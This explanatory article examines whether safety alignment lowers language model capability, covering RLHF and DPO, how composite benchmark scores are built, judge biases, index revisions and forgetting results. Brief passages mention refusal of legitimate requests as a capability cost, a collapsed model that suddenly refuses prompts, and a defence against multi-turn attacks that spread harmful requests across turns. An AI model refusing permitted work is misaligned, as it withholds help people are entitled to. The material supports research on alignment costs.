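# Whether safety alignment reduces language model capability on aggregate benchmark scores

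## What safety alignment, capability and a composite score are

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Safety alignment is the part of this later training that aims to make the model decline harmful requests and avoid harmful behaviour. Capability, which many papers call utility, is how well a model does tasks, as measured by benchmarks (standardised tests for models).

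Developers and researchers commonly judge whether safety alignment has reduced a model's capability by running the same benchmarks before and after the training and comparing composite scores. A composite score combines results on several benchmarks, usually by averaging them. Researchers call capability lost through alignment training an alignment tax, or a safety tax where the training concerns safety, and they call a gain a negative tax. People disagree about the size of the tax partly because they compare different kinds of training on different kinds of test.

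### How developers train a model, and where safety data enters

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, books and computer code from the tokens before it. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers can try to make a model safer during pretraining by choosing which text it learns from. Ngo and colleagues, cited in the same paper, removed documents if a language model was likely to produce certain trigger phrases after reading them. Models trained on the remaining text wrote less harmful material,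 but their general language modelling got slightly worse.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to imitate good replies that people have written to sample prompts. InstructGPT's SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. A safety example pairs a harmful request, such as one for help building a bomb, with a polite refusal.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using rankings of its replies. The model writes several replies to one prompt, labellers rank them, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the replies that labellers rank higher. The language model then answers more prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it so that its replies score higher. For safety, labellers rank a refusal of the bomb request above a reply that complies. Another language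 model can rank the replies instead of the labellers, using a written rubric.

Left unchecked, this process can drive a model toward odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which in slightly shortened notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

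Here x is a prompt, y a reply, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that difference. As an invented example, suppose the SFT model refuses a certain request 10% of the time and otherwise complies, and that refusing earns 1 more unit of reward than complying. Maximising the objective multiplies the odds of refusal by e^(1/β), so the refusal rate rises to about 23% with β at 1 and about 94% with β at 0.2. The same safety data can therefore change a model a little or a lot, depending on β.

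A model can still lose capability under the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to keep the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and to keep its replies varied. It measures drift from the reference model only on the training prompts, so a model could stay close to the reference on those prompts and still get worse at arithmetic. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on some public tests and mixed in updates on pretraining text to limit the drop.

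Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The developer takes pairs of replies, a preferred one (y_w) and a rejected one (y_l), and minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

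where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The reference model stays in the formula, and the KL constraint with it. Safety data here consists of pairs in which the refusal is y_w and the harmful answer is y_l.

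Many developers now add a stage that turns a chat model into a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as reinforcement learning with a reward that a simple program can compute, such as whether the final answer is correct. Safety alignment applied after this stage could also disturb the model's reasoning skill.

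### Refusal training, value alignment and filters

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to decline. Value alignment is broader and trains a model toward stated values or human preferences, such as honesty, fairness or a written set of principles. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defined an aligned system as helpful, honest and harmless. Refusing to help with a dangerous act was one item under "harmless". Much of the rest of the definition, such as answering concisely, asking for missing details and giving accurate information, would make a model more useful, and there is no obvious reason for it to lower a test score. A finding that value alignment did not lower a model's average score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of refusal training.

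Filters are separate software around a finished model. One kind blocks certain words as the model writes. Another classifies the user's request and can stop it before it reaches the model or send it to a different model, an arrangement called a fallback. Filters don't change what the model has learned. They can lower a benchmark score if the tester sends the questions through the filtered service, but not if the tester runs the model directly.

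### Three kinds of test

A multiple-choice test offers a fixed set of answers, as in "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? (A) oxygen (B) carbon dioxide (C) nitrogen (D) helium". The best-known is MMLU, a collection of questions on school and professional subjects. Testers often grade it by likelihood scoring, in which they check which option the model assigns the highest probability and don't ask it to write a reply. The model cannot refuse under this procedure, so a habit of refusing might not affect the score.

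Other tests require the model to write an answer, which a program then checks against a key. Wang and colleagues reproduce a typical arithmetic problem in which a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model must work out how many golf balls are blue, and the answer in the key is 4. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, works this way. Coding tests are similar, except that the program runs the model's code to check whether it behaves correctly. A refusal normally scores zero, like any wrong answer, and so does a correct answer in a form the checking program doesn't recognise.

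A conversational evaluation has no answer key. The model gets an open request, such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" (an example from Ouyang and colleagues), and people or another language model, as in MT-Bench, judge the reply. Askell and colleagues had contractors choose between replies from two models and converted about 6,000 such choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. The scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the contractors' limited training and incentive to finish quickly, so models with similar conversational scores can still differ in ways the judges missed.

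### The first measurements of an alignment tax

The phrase "alignment tax" seems to have been used informally before anyone measured the effect. Askell and colleagues introduced it as a general concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, and their paper contains some of the earliest measurements.

They used a very light alignment method, a prompt of 14 fictional conversations (about 4,600 words in all) in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They gave models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters the same tests with and without this prompt. They also tried "context distillation", which means fine-tuning a model until its predictions without the prompt match those it made with the prompt.

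On two Python coding tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better with it. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, both the prompt and the distilled version slightly lowered scores at every model size. Askell and colleagues concluded that larger models lose little capability, but warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce it.

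None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing anything, so the experiment bears on value alignment and hardly at all on refusal training. The prompted models also saw the test questions in a different format. For coding, the researchers recast each problem as a dialogue in which the assistant says it has tested the function and knows it is correct, which might itself improve the code that follows. On Lambada, formatting changes moved the score much more than the prompt did. These differences make it hard to say how much of either the tax or the bonus came from alignment.

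Later researchers have mostly kept comparing models before and after alignment. Young (2026) observed in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* that the field still used the term "alignment tax" informally, measured the tax as a difference in benchmark scores, and had no mathematical definition of it.

### Why the size of the tax matters

Developers have a reason to skip safety measures that make a model worse. The Alignment Forum's entry on the alignment tax, by markovial and Dakara, describes the best case as no tax, meaning that aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates lost performance from the expense of alignment work and the delay before release. Benchmark comparisons capture only lost performance. Leike also proposed measuring this loss by the extra computation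 a model needs at the time of use to regain its old score. If an aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to reach that score, the tax is 100%.

Leike argued that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch to a rival that is just as capable and less aligned. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safety measures than Stable Diffusion or Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he conceded that the products differed in other ways. Competition can also favor the more aligned model. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, since a model that tries to help is easier to use. Leike added that this preference did not reflect the effect of content restrictions, which might impose their own tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

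### Three positions

Recent papers report both gains and losses in benchmark scores after alignment. *CONGRAD* (2025), which presents a method for multilingual preference training, reports slight gains on a multilingual version of MMLU and on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tests two models while raising a setting for alignment strength from 0 to 2. With Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K fell from 82.2 to 65.5, and the unweighted average of the four tests fell from 73.0 to 69.1. With Llama 3.1-8B, the same average rose from 54.7 to 56.0, but only because the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by almost seven points. Without TruthfulQA, the Llama average fell by half a point.

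Researchers have drawn three conclusions from this kind of evidence. Some hold that safety or value alignment lowers capability enough to matter. Others hold that, when developers train carefully, alignment barely lowers capability or raises it. A third group holds that an average score cannot show which is right, because gains and losses on different abilities cancel out and the tests don't measure some losses.

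Researchers disagree about whether a fall in the score is real, and whether the safety content of the training caused it or noise, a change of format or further training of any sort would have had the same effect. They also disagree about whether a model that declines a question has lost the ability to answer it, and whether the trade-off is inherent in making a model safe or depends on the training method.

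## How benchmark results are combined into one capability score

To produce a single capability score, a researcher chooses the tests, scores the answers, converts the results to a common scale, decides whether to correct for guessing, chooses a weight for each test, and averages the results. Each of these choices can change the size of a measured alignment tax, and some can turn a loss into a gain.

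### From marked answers to an average

The simplest composite gives every test equal weight. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, write it as

$$C(\pi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_{e_k}(\pi)$$

where π is a model, K is the number of tests, and c is the model's score on test e_k, on a scale from 0 to 1. They define forgetting, F, as the composite before training minus the composite after it:

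$$F(\pi_\theta)=C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-C(\pi_\theta)$$

A positive F is an alignment tax. Kim and colleagues used five tests: MMLU, ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. They trained two models with DPO on human preferences about harmlessness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's capability score fell from 76.86 to 71.44 on a scale of 100, so F was 5.42 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 81.52 to 80.03, an F of 1.49. The developers of both models had already trained them to follow instructions, so these figures measure the capability lost through extra preference training and exclude any lost in the original alignment.

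An F of 5.42 over five tests means the scores fell by about 27 points in total. F would be the same whether Llama lost about five points on every test or about 27 on one test and none on the rest.

The result depends first on which tests are included. Kim and colleagues require tests that are unrelated to the alignment data. Without that rule, a model could raise its composite score by learning what the alignment data taught, and those gains would offset losses on other tests.

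A model's score also depends on the scoring method. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, runs AutomationBench-AA, a benchmark of office workflows. A model gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but no credit for a task if it breaks a rule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of the tasks. Giving credit only for those tasks would have lowered its score by about 27 points.

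Most test results are percentages, which a researcher can average directly. Scores from conversational tests have to be converted first. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and people usually multiply them by ten. Elo ratings have no fixed top or bottom, so someone has to choose both. For one of its tests, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the Elo rating and divides by 2,000, treating anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. A gain of 100 Elo points is then worth 5 points out of 100, but it would be worth 10 if the divisor were 1,000.

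Multiple-choice tests raise the question of guessing. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out, a model that guesses at random typically gets 25% on a test with four options. The usual correction is

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

where s is the raw score and g is the score from guessing. A fall from 65% to 64% on a four-option test becomes a fall from 53.3% to 52.0%, which is a third larger. On a test with two options the correction doubles every change, and on GSM8K, where guessing hardly ever works, it does nothing. Correcting for guessing therefore also gives multiple-choice tests more influence on the average. Hugging Face, the company that ran a well-known public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, adopted such a correction in 2024.

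Equal weights per test are a choice too. A pooled average, which counts every question equally, would let the largest test dominate.

### How one conversational test can reverse the result

Suppose a developer tests a model on four benchmarks before and after training it to refuse harmful requests. One is HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday passage. The numbers in this example are invented.

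| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65 | 64 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 80 | 80 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Mean of all four, with MT-Bench multiplied by ten | 71.25 | 71.5 |
| Mean without MT-Bench | 71.7 | 70.0 |

If the average includes MT-Bench, the developer can report a small negative alignment tax, meaning that the average score rose slightly. The model's 0.6-point gain on MT-Bench is multiplied by 10, and the resulting 6 points outweigh the 5 points it lost in total on the other tests. Without MT-Bench, the average falls by 1.7 points, mostly because of arithmetic.

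Other defensible scales change the figures again. Because the lowest possible MT-Bench mark is 1, a developer might convert marks by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9. MT-Bench then rises from 66.7 to 73.3, and the four-test mean rises by 0.42 instead of 0.25. Correcting MMLU and HellaSwag for guessing makes the loss on the three other tests 1.8 points instead of 1.7. All of these versions are arithmetically correct, but they differ in how much weight they give an improvement in conversation relative to a point in arithmetic, and developers usually choose that weight for convenience.

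### The six-test average in safety papers

Many safety papers take their capability average from the Open LLM Leaderboard or a close variant. The leaderboard's best-known version averaged scores on ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and Winogrande (choosing which of two words fits a gap in a sentence). Hugging Face changed the tests in 2024 and later retired the leaderboard, but researchers have kept using the old set.

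Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, use five of those six tests, replace ARC Challenge with IFEval, and report MT-Bench in a separate column. They wanted models to resist harmful requests that an attacker spreads over several turns of a conversation. A system prompt tells the model to assess the user's intent at each turn and commit to complying or refusing before it replies. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for making the right decision on the last turn. They also tested the prompt on models without this training, so readers can separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt.

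| Model | Version | Six-test average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 66.3 | 6.20 |
| | Prompt only | 66.3 | 5.61 |
| | Prompt and training | 66.8 | 5.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 65.0 | 6.08 |
| | Prompt only | 65.0 | 7.33 |
| | Prompt and training | 64.6 | 7.36 |

For Llama, the six-test average rose by half a point, while MT-Bench fell by about a third of a point. For Qwen, the average fell slightly and MT-Bench rose a lot. The prompt alone accounts for nearly all of Qwen's MT-Bench rise. It also accounts for all of Llama's MT-Bench fall, and training then reversed part of that fall.

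The prompt had no effect on the six-test average because Ma and colleagues ran those tests without the chat template, as plain text for the model to complete. The model therefore never went through the steps of assessing and deciding. Their average is evidence that the training left the model's underlying knowledge and arithmetic largely unchanged. The MT-Bench score more closely reflects what a user of the defended model would get.

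If Ma and colleagues had multiplied the MT-Bench score by ten and included it in the average as a seventh test, Llama's gain of about 3 points across the other six tests and its loss of 3.4 on MT-Bench would have almost cancelled. Readers would have seen roughly no loss of capability. Separate columns are more informative here, though the MT-Bench column has its own problems.

### Length and style bias in conversational judges

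A higher conversational score may reflect better answers, but it may also reflect length or formatting. Both human and model judges tend to prefer long replies, and replies with headings, lists and bold type, even when the content is no better. A judge model may also favour replies from its own model family, or whichever of two replies it is shown first.

Alignment training can directly change the length and style of a model's replies. If labellers preferred the longer reply in most of the training pairs, the model may learn to write longer replies. Kim and colleagues split the quantity that DPO increases for each pair into a part that depends on the difference in length and a part that depends on how much more the training favours each token of the preferred reply than each token of the other. The length part dominates when one reply is much longer than the other. Refusal training can make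 replies shorter, since most refusals are short.

AlpacaEval has the best-known correction for length. In this test, a judge model compares each reply with one from a fixed reference model, and the basic score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. In 2024 the test's maintainers added a length-controlled version. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the tested model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two replies. They then set this difference to zero and calculate how often the tested model would win.

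Suppose a model wins 55% of comparisons, its replies are always one standard deviation longer than the reference replies, and the regression shows that the extra length adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. A 55% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.20. Subtracting 0.3 leaves −0.10, or a win rate of 47.5%, which puts the model slightly below the reference instead of slightly above it. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between replies from two anonymous models, offers a similar correction for style that also includes counts of headings, lists and bold passages in the regression.

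These corrections can go too far, because a long reply sometimes wins by containing more of what the user needed, and the regression cannot separate that advantage from length bias. A short refusal loses because it gives no help, but the regression may attribute some of that loss to its length. The corrected score of a model that refuses too much could then be too high.

More recent tests are designed to reduce the judge's biases during scoring. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, adjusts scores for the length of the reply. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test built from simulated business projects, each comparison is decided by one judge drawn from a panel of three models from different companies. Mixing judges should dilute any bias toward one company's models, but it won't remove a bias toward long replies if all three judges share it. Artificial Analysis also scores the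 quality of analysis and presentation separately. In results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 on analysis, by 2,025 Elo points to 1,980, and trailed it on presentation, by 1,495 to 1,572. The overall ratings, which also include checks against a marking scheme, were nearly equal at 1,694 and 1,685, so they don't show either difference.

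### A weighted index and its revisions

AA-Briefcase is one part of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average that people often use to compare new commercial models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weights for version 5.0.1 (November 2026).

| Category | Test | What the model does | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with many source files | 91 | 15% |
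| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business software | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks in a terminal | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 40 | 10% |
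| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard questions of reasoning and knowledge | 1,000 | 10% |

The index weights its four categories equally, but the weight of individual items varies widely. Each of the 40 physics problems is worth a quarter of a point, as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions combined.

None of the tests in the six-test average appears here. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, in January 2026. The older tests are still useful for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that safety researchers often train, because those models score well below the maximum. The tests are much less informative about the strongest commercial models, and they do not include long tasks in which a model uses software tools.

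The index also rewards some behaviour that developers would call alignment. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task in which the model broke a rule. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered anyway, out of all those it failed to get right. If training a model to admit ignorance cut this rate by 20 points, the model's index score would rise by one point without it learning any new facts. Training a model to be honest could therefore raise its score, which would appear as a negative alignment tax.

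Artificial Analysis often revises the index, and revisions can change a score by more than many reported alignment taxes. The table tracks two Anthropic models, each at maximum effort and with a fallback.

| Date in 2026 | Index version | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 4.0 | 64.9 | |
| 16 June | 4.1 | 60 | |
| 1 September | 4.1.1 | 62 | 66 |
| Later in September | 4.3 | 50 | 53 |
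| From October | 5.0 | | 49 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on the day of its launch. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of its index, with harder tests of tool use, and the score became 60. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell 13 points during September, more than twice the loss from safety alignment that Kim and colleagues measured for Llama and almost nine times the loss for Qwen. Claude Opus 5 also fell, from 63 to 51, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from 61 to 47. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 scores 49 on version 5.0 at maximum effort and 50 at the next setting down.

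In a small update in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the tests and revised a fourth test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one version of Meta's Muse Spark gained 2.7 points, which is also more than Qwen lost from safety alignment.

In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a science test because the best models had become too good at it to tell apart. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, to 40%, to make it harder for developers to train their models for the index. After each revision it publishes new scores for existing models, so comparisons within one version remain fair. A researcher who runs the same tests before and after safety training doesn't need to compare scores across versions.

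Comparing published scores from different versions of the index can be misleading. Claude Fable 5.1 scores three or four points higher than Claude Fable 5 on both index versions for which the table lists both models. But comparing Claude Fable 5's launch score of 64.9 with Claude Fable 5.1's 53, which comes from a different version, would suggest that the newer model had lost about 12 points.

### Scores estimated from many models at once

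Ho and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by estimating how hard each test is. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. They assume that each model has a single capability, C_m, and each benchmark a difficulty, D_b, and that the two determine the score:

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

As in the DPO formula, σ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test gets 50%. The slope α_b is steep if the questions on a test are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to hard. (C here is an estimated quantity, whereas the C of Kim and colleagues is a plain average.)

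They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the observed scores. Models did not need a score on every benchmark, as long as the benchmarks had enough models in common. The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so they set both using Winogrande. Epoch AI then rescales the numbers for its public index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, gives that scale's two anchors as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

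Under this formula, a plain average can understate a loss of capability. Suppose safety training lowers a model's capability by 0.2 units, and two tests each have a slope of 1. The model's score might fall from 50% to 45% on the harder test, but only from 98.2% to 97.8% on the easier one. An average made up mostly of easy tests would therefore show almost no loss. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so a loss of 0.2 would equal more than four months of progress. That is arguably easier to interpret than a change in an average.

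The index has limits as a measure of how much capability a model loses through alignment. Ho and colleagues leave out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so a developer would need to test both the original and the aligned model on at least four. Some of their data comes from outside sources that tested models in different ways, which could hide a small loss. They also say that a single number cannot really capture a model's capability. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If safety training damaged just one skill, the overall score would reflect only part of the damage, and the rest would appear as prediction errors like these.

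An earlier method, from *Safetywashing* by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), also derives the score from differences between models. They collected results on 12 tests, including MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and Winogrande, for 27 base models and 26 chat models. They rescaled each test so its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that varies most across the models, and used each model's position on it as its capability score. Among the chat models, Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, Llama-2 7B Chat −1.86 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat −7.56.

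This method sets the weights automatically, but they depend on which models are in the collection. If MMLU scores vary half as much across models as GSM8K scores, the rescaling makes a one-point loss on MMLU count twice as much as one on GSM8K, before the component's own weights are applied. The component captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. A skill that varies independently of the others barely affects the score, so alignment could weaken that skill without a noticeable change in the score.

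Ren and colleagues built the score to find out whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from capability. They worried about "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation with the capability score, which is high if the two put the models in nearly the same order. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly. Among chat models, the correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, and both benchmarks correlated about as strongly with training compute. For comparison, two ordinary capability tests correlated at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

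The correlation that Ren and colleagues found between MT-Bench and the capability average is evidence that MT-Bench is not a pure measure of alignment. It does not by itself justify adding MT-Bench to the average as another capability test, because the models they compared differ enormously in size and training, and large models tend to do better than small ones on almost everything. Safety training does not change a model's size, and the two scores can then move in opposite directions. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama, its average rose but its MT-Bench score ended below that of the original model.

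## The case that safety alignment lowers capability

Researchers who hold that alignment lowers capability usually start from how a neural network stores what it has learned. A language model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for translation, arithmetic and refusing dangerous requests. Alignment training moves these weights toward a new objective, such as a high score from a reward model or a close match to a set of sample refusals. If the new examples contain no translation, nothing in the training corrects a change that happens to make translation worse, and after enough such changes the skill decays. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it since at least the 1990s.

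If forgetting causes the capability losses, they should grow as alignment training continues and be largest for abilities that the new data doesn't exercise. Mixing old training data with the new should reduce them. Experiments since 2022 have mostly supported these predictions, but they show much less clearly how much capability a careful developer must lose.

### InstructGPT's losses, test by test

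Ouyang and colleagues published scores for GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and for two aligned versions of it. They trained one version with RLHF alone. For the other, they combined each RLHF update with an update that trained the model to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data.

In the table, a few-shot prompt includes several solved examples of the task and a zero-shot prompt includes none. SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about a passage, and DROP questions often require counting or comparing numbers. In RTE, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a passage.

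| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | Few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | Few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
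| RTE | Few-shot | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| | Zero-shot | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

RLHF alone lowered the few-shot score by almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and by more than 13 on translation. The version with 6 billion parameters lost less, 10 points on SQuADv2 and fewer than 6 on translation. Askell and colleagues had seen an advantage in large models using a much lighter method, but it did not carry over here. A GPT-3 model with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning scored 65.9 on SQuADv2 and 35.9 on DROP with few-shot prompts, so most of the loss on those two tests seems to have come from the reinforcement learning.

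Adding pretraining text recovered all of the few-shot loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. On zero-shot DROP, it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost. Part of the remaining loss may come from answer format, because DROP's scoring favors short answers that match the key, and a model that has learned to converse might write a full sentence when the prompt contains no examples to copy.

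The five few-shot scores have a plain average of 57.1 for GPT-3, 50.7 after RLHF alone and 59.7 after RLHF with pretraining text. Judged by the average alone, the final model was more capable than GPT-3, but it was still 3 points worse at translation.

In a version with 1.3 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues restored the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, with little loss of reward, by giving enough weight to the pretraining text. Without pretraining text, a KL penalty 100 times its usual strength did not restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. Forgetting would explain the difference, because the penalty acts only on the prompts used in alignment training, whereas pretraining text exercises a far wider range of skills.

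The length of training also mattered. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of the RLHF run, scores on both reading tests started above the original GPT-3 model's and ended slightly below them, even though the training included pretraining text.

However, InstructGPT is weak evidence about refusal training. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in the training data, and they published a sample reply in which the finished model gives tips for stealing from a grocery store. They mainly measured the effect of training a model to follow instructions in ways that labellers liked, which is value alignment in the broad sense.

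### Losses that grow with the reward

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, came closer to studying safety alignment, because their preference data covered harmlessness as well as helpfulness. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They measured all losses from that point, so the figures exclude any capability lost during this initial training.

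The researchers' main method was a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. The language model wrote 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best reply to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model on those replies. They repeated this for ten rounds and tested the language model along the way.

As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues plot these scores as curves and don't tabulate the losses. Early in training, the gain in common sense could have offset the losses in reading and translation, leaving a composite score little changed. With longer training, all three scores declined.

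These results are consistent with forgetting, but forgetting may not explain all of them. The common-sense tests are mostly multiple-choice, while the reading and translation tests require the model to write its answers. A change in how the model phrases its answers could lower the written scores before the multiple-choice ones.

Lin and colleagues also tried several ways to limit the damage, including stopping training early and penalising changes to the weights. These methods reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after training gave the best compromise. People who believe the tax is real consider this trade-off as important as the original losses, because it suggests that a developer who protects old skills gives up some alignment.

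Alignment training can also damage a model more abruptly. When Lin and colleagues used PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, with a very weak KL penalty, training collapsed before the model reached its highest reward. Typically, the model suddenly refused to answer prompts or wrote incomplete sentences. A model in that state would do badly on almost any written test, but the cause would be unstable training rather than the gradual loss of unused skills.

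Preference training still lowers the scores of newer models, as the losses that Kim and colleagues measured for Llama and Qwen in 2026 show.

### How a safety update can reduce reasoning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, put the argument about forgetting into mathematical form for reasoning models. They define the safety tax as

$$\mathcal{T}_r=\max\big(0,\;J_r(\theta_0)-J_r(\theta)\big)$$

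where θ₀ stands for the model's weights before safety alignment, θ for the weights afterwards, and J_r for the model's average score on harmless reasoning problems. This is still a difference in test scores. It also has an awkward property if anyone applies it to noisy measurements. A fall counts as a tax but a rise counts as zero, so random variation alone produces a positive tax on average. If safety training had no effect and the measured difference had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average tax would be about 0.8 points.

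Their analysis of a single training step is more useful. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss. Sun and colleagues compare a step that trains only reasoning with a step that trains both, and find that adding safety reduces reasoning performance by approximately

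$$\Delta^{\text{tax}}\approx-\eta\,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The inner product is positive if the two gradients point broadly the same way. A step toward safety then improves reasoning as well. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the step costs some reasoning performance.

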